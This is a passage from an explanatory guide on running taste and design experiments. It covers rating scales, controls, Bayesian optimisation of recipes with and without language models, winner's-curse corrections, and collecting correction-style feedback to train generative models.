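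One of the delicious burgers scored 5.7 for overall liking and the Big Mac 5.3. The bean burger scored 3.8, just below the neutral point of 4. In a choice between the bean burger and the Big Mac, most people would presumably have picked the Big Mac, and the developer would have learned only that, which is less useful than the ticks.

| Word ticked | Bean burger | Big Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Earthy | 55% | 2% |
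| Dry | 51% | 18% |
| Soft | 50% | 25% |
| Bland | 43% | 21% |
| Grainy | 42% | 7% |
| Savoury | 27% | 53% |

The meatless mushroom burger helps to narrow down why the bean burger scored low. Even more people called the mushroom burger earthy (63%) and just as many called it soft, but 53% also found it moist, and it scored 4.8. Dryness and blandness therefore look like better explanations than earthiness. The recipes fit this, since the mushroom burger contained 78 grams of mayonnaise, while the bean burger had no sauce and the chefs had been told not to add ingredients. An obvious next version would add a tomato salsa, which should do little harm to the nutrition score, but nobody has tested this.

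The evidence that the delicious burger beat the Big Mac is weaker than the evidence that the bean burger lost. Based on the published averages and spreads, the probability of a gap as large as 0.4 points is about 0.04 if people like the two burgers equally. The researchers made 15 comparisons without correcting for their number, so there was roughly an even chance that at least one would look significant by luck. However, their test was probably less sensitive than it could have been, because it treated the ratings as coming from separate groups even though everyone ate all six burgers.

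Preparation also differed. The researchers bought the Big Macs, while chefs cooked the other burgers, so freshness may explain some of the gap. The model generated only ingredients and quantities. An executive chef decided the cooking method, the amount of salt and details such as using Gruyère where the list said "other cheese", so the tasters were rating the chef's work as well as the model's. A home cook with the same list might make a worse burger.

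### Google's 144 cookies

In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017), Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe how Google developed a chocolate chip cookie through repeated tastings. A program called Vizier used the scores so far to propose the next recipes. At Google's office in Pittsburgh, the team baked 90 recipes over eight days, usually 12 at a time. Coworkers tasted a control cookie and rated the others as better or worse than it.

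The team changed the test as it went along. On the first day some cookies ran out and some tasters ate worryingly many, so the team cut the cookies in half from then on. Two tasters found the five-point scale too coarse, so the team switched to a seven-point one. The first control was a packaged cookie, Chips Ahoy. The new cookies regularly beat it, so from the fifth day the team baked a control alongside them, which was also more similar to the cookies under test. Vizier could still use the earlier results, because its method allowed for scores that had all shifted or stretched.

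The researchers then moved to Google's headquarters in California, hoping for much more data. The cookies were one of about four desserts at lunch there. Controls were impractical, so people rated each cookie from 1 ("Unpleasant") to 7 ("Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had").

| | Pittsburgh | California |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 90 | 54 |
| Cookies baked per recipe | about 20 | about 1,000 |
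| Reference | Control cookie | None |
| Where people answered | At the tasting | On a tablet near the exit |
| Replies | About 31 per tasting, at least 80% of those who came | 7 per 100 cookies served |
| Ratings per recipe | about 26 | about 56 |

The Pittsburgh figure for ratings per recipe is an estimate based on 31 people each rating about 10 of 12 recipes. By that estimate, 50 times as many cookies produced only about twice as many ratings. Kochanski and colleagues attribute this to the distance between eating and scoring. A developer with a limited budget would do better to put the rating form next to the food than to cook more.

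Each of the three bakeries made a different recipe on a given day and supplied its own group of about five cafés, so a recipe could score well because its bakery was better or its customers more generous. A control from each bakery could have revealed this.

Google's food service insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes before serving the cookies to employees in the cafés. When a chef changed a recipe, the team replaced Vizier's version in the database with the chef's, so that the score would apply to the recipe that was actually baked. The chefs made most of their edits early, before they came to trust the unusual suggestions. The researchers considered the edits essential in California, but recording them reliably took time and communication.

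The best recipes differed between the sites. The table gives the cookie with the highest average rating at each site and the one that Vizier's final model predicted would be best, all for 167 grams of flour.

| | Sugar | Cayenne | Chocolate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, highest rated | 108 g | 1/4 tsp | 196 g dark |
| Pittsburgh, predicted best | 262 g | 1/4 tsp | 186 g dark |
| California, highest rated | 127 g | 1/8 tsp | 245 g milk |
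| California, predicted best | 90 g | almost none | 259 g dark |

Kochanski and colleagues report that tasters in California preferred much less sugar, which is true of the predicted recipes, but the highest-rated cookie in California had slightly more sugar than the highest-rated one in Pittsburgh. The difference in cayenne is more consistent. Many tasters enjoyed the cayenne and others did not, and an average score hides that disagreement.

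The researchers suggest that the two populations may have different tastes, but the conditions also differed. The California bakeries chilled the dough overnight, and people there ate the cookies as a lunchtime dessert instead of in an experiment among colleagues. Baking Pittsburgh's winner in California would have been a simple way to learn more.

The top score in California was 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent", but luck probably raised it. If all 54 recipes had been equally good, and individual ratings had varied as much as they did for the Big Mac, the highest average would still have been nearly half a point above the overall mean. A developer should therefore make the winning recipe again and use the second score to judge how good it is.

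### One household, one soup a week

A family that cooks one new soup a week tests 52 recipes in a year, about as many as the Pittsburgh team baked in four or five sessions. *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products*, a review, considers the nine-point scale most reliable with at least 60 people and unsuitable for small studies. But a family of four only needs to know what its own members like, not what strangers will like, so four honest opinions cover everyone, and the main source of error is that the same people rate the same soup differently from week to week.

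For a control, the cook can make one large batch of ordinary lentil soup, freeze it in small portions and thaw one each week. Everyone eats a few spoonfuls of the control, then eats the new soup and rates it from −3 (much worse than the control) to 3 (much better). Freezing changes the texture a little, but in much the same way for every portion. When the batch runs low, the cook should serve the old control and its replacement together once, so that the family knows how the two compare.

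The notes can fit on one page:

- the recipe as cooked, with weights, brands and every change the cook made
- the real cooking time, and anything that went wrong
- who ate, how hungry they were and whether anyone was ill
- each person's score against the control, written down before discussion
- whether salt, thickness, acidity and spice were too low, right or too high
- any words that come to mind, such as "watery" or "gritty"
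- whether each person would eat it again next week

The other diners shouldn't know what the cook changed, because someone told that this week's soup has half the salt will probably notice that it tastes less salty.

One week's score is weak evidence. Suppose the family's average score for the same recipe typically varies by 0.7 points from one week to the next. The gap between two equally good soups, each cooked once, then typically varies by about 1 point, so a 1-point lead means little. Cooking each soup four times reduces the typical error in the gap to 0.5 points but takes eight weeks. The family can estimate its own variation by cooking one recipe three times during the first two months without announcing the repeats.

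Each repeat takes a week, so the cook should repeat a soup only when the result could change a decision. A soup that beats the current favourite is worth cooking again before it becomes the new favourite, because a first high score is often partly luck. A promising soup spoiled by an accident, such as a burnt pan or very old lentils, is also worth a second try. If everyone disliked a soup that the cook made correctly, cooking it again would probably waste a week.

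If two favourites are close, the cook can freeze a portion of each and thaw them on the same evening. One person then serves the soups in pairs of small, unlabelled cups, with a few spoonfuls in each, and changes the order at random. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) analyses tests of this kind, in which the same person makes several blind choices in one session. With four pairs, someone who can't tell the soups apart has a 1 in 8 chance of picking the same one every time. With six pairs, the chance falls to 1 in 32.

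## Choosing the next version when each trial is expensive

A family that cooks one new soup a week can score every soup fairly and still not know what to change next. A recipe with seven adjustable amounts and five possible levels of each has 78,125 versions, which would take about 1,500 years to try at one a week. Cooks usually change one amount at a time, but this misses combinations, such as extra lemon that tastes right only with extra salt. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of past trials to choose the next version, and it suits cases like this, where each trial takes hours.

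### Predicting the scores of untried soups

The method has five steps.

1. Choose the quantities to vary and a range for each. Kochanski and colleagues set their cookie ranges wide enough to cover several recipes from the internet.
2. Make a few versions spread across the ranges, and score them.
3. Fit a model that gives every untried version a predicted score and an uncertainty. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that versions with similar amounts get similar scores. Its predictions are precise near versions that people have tried and vague far from them.
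4. Calculate the expected improvement of the untried versions, and make the one with the most.
5. Add the new score, fit the model again and repeat until the budget runs out.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a version would beat the best score so far:

expected improvement = average of max(score − best so far, 0)

A version that turns out worse counts as 0 instead of a loss, because the cook can always go back to the old recipe. If the model's prediction is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the best score so far is b, the average is

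expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − b) / s

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose a cook varies the salt in a pot of lentil soup from 4 to 12 grams and the simmering time from 25 to 55 minutes. The best of the first five soups had 8 grams and 40 minutes, and scored 6.2 out of 9. The model then makes these predictions for three untried soups:

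| Salt and time | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 6.2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 g, 42 min | 6.3 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.14 |
| 9 g, 46 min | 6.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 12 g, 25 min | 4.9 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.02 |

For the soup at 42 minutes, z is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.14. That soup has the highest predicted score and the best chance of winning, but it is almost the same as the current favourite, so it could win only by a little. The cook should make the soup with 9 grams and 46 minutes. If it scores 6.7, the model will raise its predictions for similar soups, and the next one will have to beat 6.7. If it scores 5.5, the model will lower them, and the cook will probably change the recipe in a different direction next.

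The method needs quantities that change the result smoothly. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) reports that the method performs poorly with more than about 20 of them. A recipe writer can choose from thousands of ingredients, so somebody has to narrow the list first.

### Thirty plant-based yogurts

Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, gave that job to a language model. They worked with a food company whose database lists about 88,000 ingredients. The company's AI agent wrote a starting recipe for a nine-ingredient plant-based yogurt that included coconut cream, tapioca starch and lemon juice. The researchers fixed the amounts of a soy protein and a calcium supplement, and used Bayesian optimisation to set the amounts of the other seven ingredients.

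Five trained tasters scored each yogurt from 0 to 15 on four qualities. The aim was to match a target profile, and the researchers summarised the match in one number:

utility = 1 − (average error across the qualities / 15)

| | Target | Starting recipe | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Creaminess | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tanginess | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Uniformity | 13 | 13 | 12.5 |
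| Utility | 1 | 0.767 | 0.992 |

The starting recipe has errors of 7, 2, 5 and 0, an average of 3.5, so its utility is 1 − 3.5/15 = 0.767. The best recipe missed one target by half a point.

The laboratory made three recipes per round for ten rounds. A round took about four hours, while calculating the next three recipes took less than a minute on a laptop. In the first two rounds, the recipes were spread across the ranges. From the third round, the optimiser chose each recipe while accounting for the others in the round, so that the three would not be near-copies. Utility reached 0.950 in round 4 and 0.992 in round 7. Compared with the starting recipe, the best one had nearly three times as much tapioca starch and xanthan gum, which thicken the yogurt, 30% less lemon juice and about a quarter of the salt.

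From round 4 on, most recipes contained the maximum permitted amounts of water and tapioca starch. A better recipe may therefore lie outside the permitted ranges, and a developer who notices this during a project should widen them.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a plant-based cottage cheese, varying nine ingredients and scoring six qualities. Utility rose from 0.761 to 0.956, again over 30 recipes. (The paper gives 0.776 and 0.975 because its six weights add up to 1.02.) The tasters' scores for dairy flavour rose only from 3 to 5, against a target of 7.

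### The food scientist's attempts

A professional food scientist who had never worked on plant-based dairy also tried to match the yogurt profile. Working from scratch for about 40 hours, the scientist started 29 recipes, abandoned 19 and reached a utility of 0.850. In a second experiment, the scientist started from the AI agent's recipe and reached 0.867 within ten rounds, which again took about 40 hours. The optimiser had reached 0.992 from the same recipe in similar laboratory time.

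The optimiser had 30 scored recipes to learn from, while the scientist had 10. The scientist could have made three recipes per round but didn't think it was feasible, because each change depended on how the last yogurt had tasted. The optimiser can plan several recipes at once, which is a real advantage.

But the best yogurt in the optimiser's first round already scored 0.917, more than anything the scientist made. Nobody had used a taster's score to choose the recipes in that round. The first round accounts for two thirds of the yogurt's total improvement and more than a third of the cottage cheese's. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the list of ingredients, the ranges and making several different recipes at once. Making 30 spread-out recipes without the optimiser would show how much it added. Thomas and colleagues suggest a similar comparison as a next step.

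They ran the procedure once per product and compared it with one scientist, so the gap could differ with another run or another scientist. The tasters judged only how closely each yogurt matched the profile, and nobody recorded whether they liked it. The best yogurt is half coconut cream, but none of the four scores measures whether it tastes of coconut. A developer can use average liking as the score instead, but ordinary people's liking varies more than trained tasters' measurements, so each score would need more people.

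### Who should set the amounts

Thomas and colleagues also simulated the division of labour on 24 tasks. Each task was to mix plant ingredients so that eight nutritional values, such as protein and salt, came close to those of an animal product. A language model saw the names of about 100 ingredients but not their nutritional values. After each recipe, it received one number, the distance from the target. In one arrangement, the model proposed every recipe. In the other, it chose up to nine ingredients and proposed a first recipe, and an optimiser then adjusted the amounts.

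The table shows the average distance after ten rounds of three recipes each. A typical random recipe has a distance of 1, and lower is better. In the noisy version, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 to every measurement to imitate a tasting panel.

| Language model | Alone, no noise | With optimiser, no noise | Alone, noise | With optimiser, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
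| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Without noise, two of the three models did about as well alone as with the optimiser. With noise, all three had a lower average distance when paired with the optimiser, although the difference for Gemini was not statistically significant. An optimiser that searched all the ingredients without a language model reached 0.52 without noise and 0.70 with noise.

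The language models were better at choosing ingredients than amounts. In Claude's first recipes, wrong amounts accounted for 0.54 of the distance and the choice of ingredients for 0.21. When the scores were noisy, Claude tended to settle on whichever recipe had scored well by chance and propose small variations on it. Telling it how large the random errors were did not help.

The researchers also gave the language models a tool for running code, which would have let the models set up an optimiser themselves. None did so in 168 runs, and in 100 of those runs the language model didn't fit any statistical model to its results. For now, a developer who wants an optimiser has to build it into the process.

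These simulations probably understate how well language models would do in a kitchen. They gave the model only a distance, so it couldn't use cooking knowledge to work out what went wrong, as it could with a comment like "watery and too sour". The simulated scores also measured nutrition, which follows simple arithmetic, rather than taste.

The arrangement fails if the language model leaves out something essential. Suppose a good soup needs six particular ingredients, and the model has an independent 90% chance of including each one. Its chance of including all six is 0.9^6, or 53%. At 20% per ingredient, the chance is less than one in 10,000. In one test, only six of 200 variables mattered, and a simulated expert identified each of those six 20% of the time while also picking a tenth of the irrelevant ones. It did worse than choosing settings at random.

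Tasks with many good answers leave more room for omissions. If there are three good soups, each with six ingredients and none in common, the chance of covering every ingredient of at least one soup is 90%, compared with 53% if there is only one good soup. In practice, a model's omissions are unlikely to be independent, since one that overlooks acidity will leave out both lemon and vinegar.

### The highest of 30 scores

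The yogurt's score of 0.992 comes from a single tasting and is the highest of 30, so luck probably raised it, as with the top cookie score in California. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this upward bias.

If 30 lentil soups all deserve exactly 6.0 out of 9, and a panel's average score is typically off by 0.5, the highest of the 30 scores will be about 7.0. With ten soups it will be about 6.8, and with 100 about 7.3. A developer who announces the soup that scored 7.0 has not found a better soup, and testing more soups would make the top score look more impressive.

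Real soups differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true quality varies between soups by as much as the panel's error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, the highest of 30 scores averages 7.4 and the soup that received it deserves 6.7. In general,

expected quality of the winner = average score + R × (winner's score − average score)

where R is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of true quality plus the variance of the panel's error. Here R is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or one half. The developer can estimate the panel's error by serving the same recipe several times.

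Tasting the winner again corrects the overstatement, because the luck in the first score doesn't carry over to the second. In this example the second score will average 6.7. The developer should report that score alone, since averaging it with the first gives about 7.1 and keeps half of the error. If several soups are close, the developer can taste the top five again, choose the one with the best average over both tastings, and report its score from a third tasting.

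Luck can also make a developer pick the wrong recipe. In simulations with noise and 20 recipes made one at a time, the best recipe the optimiser tried had a true distance of 0.429, but the one with the best measured score had a true distance of 0.499. Choosing by the fitted model's predictions, which take into account how similar recipes scored, reduced the distance slightly to 0.489.

The same effect favours the optimiser over the food scientist, because the highest of 30 scores owes more to luck than the highest of ten. The advantage is probably small. If all the yogurts had been equally good and the random error in utility had been 0.03, the extra 20 tries would have raised the optimiser's top score by about 0.015 on average, compared with the actual gap of 0.125. The 0.03 is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure the panel's error by serving the same recipes repeatedly.

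### Learning from choices instead of scores

All of this assumes that people can give consistent scores. A control sample helps, but people who are new to a set of designs don't yet know what counts as a 5 or a 7. Preferential Bayesian optimisation asks them only which version they prefer. *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) describes the form that Eric Brochu and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program shows a person the best version so far and the version with the greatest expected improvement.

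The program has no scores, so it estimates them from the choices. It looks for scores that make the recorded choices likely, for instance under the Bradley–Terry formula, and that are similar for similar versions. It then calculates predictions, uncertainties and expected improvement as before. When a cook prefers the soup with 9 grams of salt to the one with 8, the estimates rise for all soups with close to 9 grams.

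Each choice between two versions gives at most one bit of information, so finding a good version this way can take many rounds. Koyama and colleagues replaced the pair with a slider that runs from the best version so far to the one with the greatest expected improvement, with blends of the two in between. The person drags the slider until the picture looks best. The program records that the person preferred this position to both ends, then draws the next slider through it or through another leading version.

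Koyama and colleagues compared sliders with choices between two or four pictures by asking crowd workers to match a photograph's colours to a reference picture. Sliders brought the colours closer in fewer rounds. The researchers then used sliders to improve photographs that had no reference. Each photograph took 15 rounds, with at least five workers per round, and cost $5.25. For each one, 33 people compared the slider version with the original and with automatic corrections from two Adobe programs. Between 23 and 32 of them chose the slider version, depending on the photograph. The researchers claim only that their method can find a version most people like, not that it is better than the software.

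The researchers also used a simple check for careless answers, which would work with other kinds of feedback. Every worker did each task twice, with the ends of the slider reversed the second time. The researchers discarded the answers if the two differed by more than a quarter of the slider's length.

The 2020 paper by Koyama, Sato and Goto extends the slider to a gallery. The program shows 25 versions of a photograph in a five-by-five grid. One mixture of settings changes across the grid, and another changes down it. The person clicks the best version, and the grid zooms in on similar ones. After four clicks, the round ends and the program builds a new grid around the winner. With simulated users, the gallery needed far fewer rounds than the slider.

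Six people, five of them novices, tried it on two photographs each, with 12 colour settings. In 11 of the 12 tasks they pressed a button to say they were satisfied, after 5.4 rounds on average. A round took about 15 seconds, so they needed roughly 80 seconds per photograph. The study shows that novices can use a gallery, but not that they do better with one than with a slider or ordinary pairs, which it didn't test. One participant wanted to see the original photograph alongside the grid, where it would have served as a control.

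Galleries work for pictures because people can take in 25 of them at a glance, but 25 versions of a soup would require 25 pots. A cook can still use something like a slider for ingredients that go in at the end. Each person adds salt or lemon juice to their own bowl until it tastes best, and the cook weighs how much they used. The cook then learns everyone's preferred amount from one pot. This doesn't work for simmering time, or for ingredients that have to cook.

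Screen designs fall in between. A gallery can show 25 combinations of text size, spacing and contrast, but Koyama, Sato and Goto's method can't handle separate options such as different layouts or fonts. The method also finds the screen that looks best, which may not be the easiest to use.

### Rankings with gaps, and newer systems

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of giving feedback to an optimiser. They randomly divided 360 people between the six methods and two tasks: shortening news articles and improving the colours of photographs. For the articles, the optimiser adjusted four settings of a program that writes summaries, such as the maximum length. People could stop after four rounds if they were satisfied.

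People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two or rated several together. Ou and colleagues recommend showing several results and letting people rank them with gaps, so that they can place a clear winner well above the rest. For photographs, this method led to higher scores than all the others. For summaries, it had a significant advantage over rating one result at a time but not over the other ways of ranking, and choosing between two did better on the optimiser's own estimates of quality. Their 2022 study used a much weaker language model than today's.

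Newer systems apply these ideas to image generators, whose output depends on far more than a dozen settings. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the user picks the images in each set that are closest to what they have in mind. The optimiser then adjusts a small number of controls inside the generator to produce the next set. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025) choose the comparisons that will reveal most about a user's taste. They adapted an image generator to individual styles with fewer questions than they needed when choosing comparisons at random.

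Another way to reduce the number of trials with real people is to train the optimiser on simulated users first. Liao and Steimle (2025) did this in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* and tested the optimiser on a virtual-reality keyboard that people type on in mid-air. The method should suit screen designs, because researchers have reasonable models of how people point and type. Using it for soup would require a model that predicts taste, and the 2024 language models that researchers tested on this did no better than a rule based on fat and salt.

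### When to ask for a revision instead

The simplest next step is often to tell the language model how the soup scored and ask for a new recipe. Thomas and colleagues recommend this when the budget allows very few trials, when the first recipe is already close to right, or when the scores contain little noise and the model is strong. In their noise-free simulations, which tried one recipe at a time, Claude alone had the best result on 14 of the 24 tasks after five recipes. After ten, Claude alone and Claude with the optimiser each led on 11 tasks. After 20, Claude with the optimiser led on 18. A household that plans to cook a soup four or five times can therefore skip the optimiser.

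Asking is also better when the change isn't an amount. An optimiser that varies salt and simmering time will never try frying the cumin first or using green lentils. Most improvements to a story aren't changes in amount either. A developer could vary a story's length or its share of dialogue, but two drafts written with the same settings can differ so much that their scores would be little help in choosing the settings.

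The cook can combine the two approaches by first asking for revisions until the ingredients and method seem right, then using an optimiser to adjust three or four amounts. It is best to settle the ingredients before starting the optimiser, because in the simulations, letting the language model add up to two more ingredients after ten recipes didn't improve the result after 20.

Cooking one recipe twice early on helps to decide when to switch from a language model to an optimiser that allows for noise. If the recipe's two scores differ by 0.2 points while different recipes differ by 2, the scores are reliable and a language model can probably work from them. If the same recipe scores 5 one week and 6.5 the next, the model is likely to base its next revision on a lucky score. The optimiser is then safer, provided there is time for at least ten more soups.

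## Asking for corrections instead of choices

A soup that scores 5 out of 9 has something wrong with it, but the score doesn't show whether the fault is in the salt, the lentils or the instructions. With correction feedback, the rater says or shows what to change by writing a comment, marking a region or editing the output. A cook who writes "far too much water in step 3" has reported what is wrong, where it is and that the amount should be reduced.

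The location of a fault alone can give as much information as several choices. If a recipe has 12 steps and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, naming the faulty step gives log2(12), or about 3.6 bits, while choosing between two recipes gives at most 1 bit.

A correction can also point to a version that the model never offered. Imagine two lentil soup recipes that both boil the lemon juice for 40 minutes, which dulls it. Whichever one the cook picks, the preference pair rewards a recipe with boiled lemon juice. More choices between recipes like these won't teach the model to add the juice at the end, but one comment could. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) make the same point about screen designs. Excellent designs are often unusual, so a model seldom produces one for people to choose.

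Corrections also suit tasks with many good answers. On a checkout screen where the total is hard to find, one designer might colour the total and another might move it into an empty area. Both versions can go into the training data as improvements on the original without contradicting each other. Corrections still conflict when people have opposite tastes, for example if one taster wants the soup thicker and another wants it thinner.

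### From a remark to a preference pair

The usual training methods need pairs of outputs, so developers turn each correction into a pair. The original output is always the rejected version, and the preferred version depends on the kind of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | Preferred version | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Writes what is wrong | A language model's rewrite that follows the comment | The comment is too vague to act on |
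| Marked region | Draws a box on a picture and comments on it | A rewrite in which each comment applies to the part under the box | Faults of the whole have no region |
| Highlighted passage | Marks words as liked or disliked and gives reasons | A rewrite of the disliked passages | The new passage may not fit the rest |
| Direct edit | Makes the change | The person's own version | Slow, and needs skill |

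Of the four kinds of correction, a direct edit is the only one in which a person has seen the preferred version before it enters the data. With the other three, the rewrite is recorded as an improvement although nobody has checked it. A collector can check by showing the rewrite to the person who complained and asking whether it fixed the fault. This takes seconds for a screen, but a soup requires cooking another pot.

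### Twenty-one designers and four interfaces

Wu and colleagues at Apple compared three kinds of correction with ordinary side-by-side choice. An open language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, generated 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, a program that scores screenshots for design quality, selected the best eight for each description. Twenty-one professional designers, with 2 to more than 30 years of experience, then gave feedback in video calls of about an hour. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of the four interfaces, in random order.

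The first interface showed designers two screens and asked which was better designed or, if both were poor, which was the better starting point. In the second, they wrote a list of comments on one screen. In the third, they drew boxes and points on the screen and attached a comment to each, which the researchers call sketching. In the fourth, they edited the screen in a design program.

Six members of the research team then looked at a sample of the resulting pairs and picked the better screen in each. They didn't know which interface a pair came from or which version was meant to be better. The table shows how often their 695 judgements matched the designers' feedback.

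| Interface | Screens or pairs completed | Average time for each | Agreement | Model trained on the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1,063 | 12 s | 49.2% | Worse than before |
| Comments | 152 | 87 s | 57.3% | No gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 s | 63.6% | Best of all |
| Direct edits | 64 | 207 s | 76.1% | Better than before |

Designers wrote shorter comments when they attached them to a box, averaging 42 characters compared with 87 without one. They also left more of them, at 2.7 per screen instead of 1.9. With a box, designers asked for specific changes such as "make this text larger", while comments without one tended to be general criticism such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", which doesn't make clear what a language model should change.

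For the last column, the researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. They added pairs labelled by UIClip because the designers had seen few very bad screens. They used each reward model to score new pages, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder to favour the highest-scoring page for each description over a random one. The same six team members then compared screens from the four trained models, the original model and a model trained with UIClip alone, without knowing which was which.

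Sketches beat direct edits even though the edits had higher agreement. Wu and colleagues think this is because there were nearly three times as many sketches. The reward model trained on the 181 sketched-on screens also improved two other models, and the better one beat GPT-5, which was then OpenAI's flagship. All the models that improved belong to the Qwen family, so the feedback might transfer less well to other families.

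### Why the agreement rates are hard to compare

An edited screen differs clearly from its original because a designer has just removed a fault from it, while two unedited screens may each have a different fault and a different merit. The team members could therefore agree more often about edits simply because those pairs were easier to judge. To test this, several designers could independently judge both kinds of pair. If they agree about the edited pairs and split on the unedited ones, the difference in agreement comes from the pairs and is little evidence of how carefully people used each interface.

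The filtering made the choices harder still, because UIClip had already removed the worst 24 of every 32 pages and designers mostly chose between two plausible ones. Wu and colleagues expected this to lower agreement. Designers would probably agree more often on unfiltered pages, but many of those choices would only separate a broken page from a working one, which a program can do more easily.

The rates are also imprecise. Their plain average is close to the overall rate of 61.7%, so each interface probably had about a quarter of the 695 judgements. Each rate therefore has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. Edits are clearly ahead of sketches, but the gaps between choices and comments and between comments and sketches could each be due to chance.

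This matters most for the choices, because there were so many. If agreement is treated as accuracy, the formula for bits gives about 13 bits for all the edits together, 10 for the sketches, 2 for the comments and almost none for the choices. But if the true rate for choices were 56%, which is within the margin of error, the 1,063 choices would carry 11 bits, nearly as much as the edits. The formula also overstates the information in the edits, because it assumes that either version was equally likely to be better beforehand, when a version that a professional has just repaired is more likely to be better.

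The training results are better evidence because they show how each kind of feedback affected the model for the same amount of designers' time, but they also have weaknesses. The six judges had helped to run the study, and they judged by side-by-side choice, the format in which they and the designers had agreed no more often than chance. The 405 comparisons come to about 27 for each pair of models, so one model has to win 20 of them before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Everyone judged screenshots, so they would have missed a button that looks fine but is hard to find.

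The poor result for comments is probably the most out of date of these findings. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from 2024, had to turn remarks about hierarchy into working code, and Wu and colleagues expected stronger models to do this better. Models in late 2026 are much better at editing code. A developer who has access to designers should still start with sketches, which are quicker than edits and less vague than comments, but should also try plain comments again with a current model.

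### Marking passages in a text

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* applies the same idea to writing. Its raters marked passages in pairs of long answers, which took little longer than just choosing the better answer. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote the answers to demanding questions about a document such as a restaurant review or a news story.

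In a pilot, three people highlighted passages and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, including "It's too wordy". Four new raters then highlighted passages, ticked the reasons that applied, and chose the better answer in each pair. In 277 answers, they highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked.

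The small model then revised each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage at a time. An answer with five disliked passages becomes a chain of six versions, and every two consecutive versions form a preference pair. The versions in each pair differ in one known respect, unlike two separately written answers.

The researchers trained the model on different kinds of pairs. Four people compared the results in 263 side-by-side choices, and the researchers used these to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The last column shows each rating as an expected share of wins against the untrained model.

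| Pairs used for training | Elo rating | Expected wins against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 | 62% |
| Original and version with the first fault repaired | 1525 | 69% |
| Original and fully revised version | 1612 | 79% |
| Single steps, reduced to the same number of pairs | 1620 | 80% |
| All single steps | 1634 | 81% |

Corrections did better than choices, but the human judgements leave the size of the gap very uncertain. The gap between the first row and the last is 169 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247. An automatic judge made far more comparisons, which gave a larger and more certain gap of 207 to 291 points. Style can sway such judges, so the two sources' agreement that corrections did better is more reliable than either estimate of the gap.

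The models trained on corrections had an extra stage of training, in which they learned to imitate the fully revised answers. That stage explains little of the gap, because a model that had only this stage scored no better than the untrained one. The long chain of steps didn't help much either. Pairing the original with the full revision worked almost as well, and a developer can produce that revision in one pass. Training on a sample of the steps was also nearly as effective, which suggests that it would be enough for raters to mark one or two passages in each answer.

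DPO can fail when the corrections are small. When the researchers used it on the single steps, the model's output sometimes degenerated completely. DPO trains the model to widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected text, and when the two are nearly identical, it can do so while making both less likely. The researchers switched to a related method designed for similar pairs. Anyone training on light edits to a story should check some of the model's output early.

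The raters agreed moderately about which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark. The researchers argue that the differences in marking aren't conflicts, since nobody had to mark every fault and each rater might accept the others' marks. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the raters whether they accepted each other's marks. Showing one rater's marks to another would quickly test this and also reveal passages that one reader loves and another would cut.

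A revision can make a text worse even when it fixes every marked fault. The paper mentions that intermediate versions in a chain of revisions may be inconsistent in style. Stories are especially prone to this, because a livelier second paragraph can make the untouched third one seem flat. The paper's list of reasons covers answers based on documents, so stories and other tasks would need their own lists.

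### Using edits and written criticism

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to learn from a user who edits a model's output. The developer can train the model to produce the edited text, treat the edited text as preferred to the original, or count the amount of editing as a cost for the model to reduce. If a cook edits a recipe, the first two methods teach the model what the cook wanted, but the third only measures how much the cook changed, which can mislead. Changing "1 tbsp salt" to "1 tsp salt" removes one letter and keeps the soup from being too salty, while rewriting a chatty introduction can change 80 words without affecting the taste.

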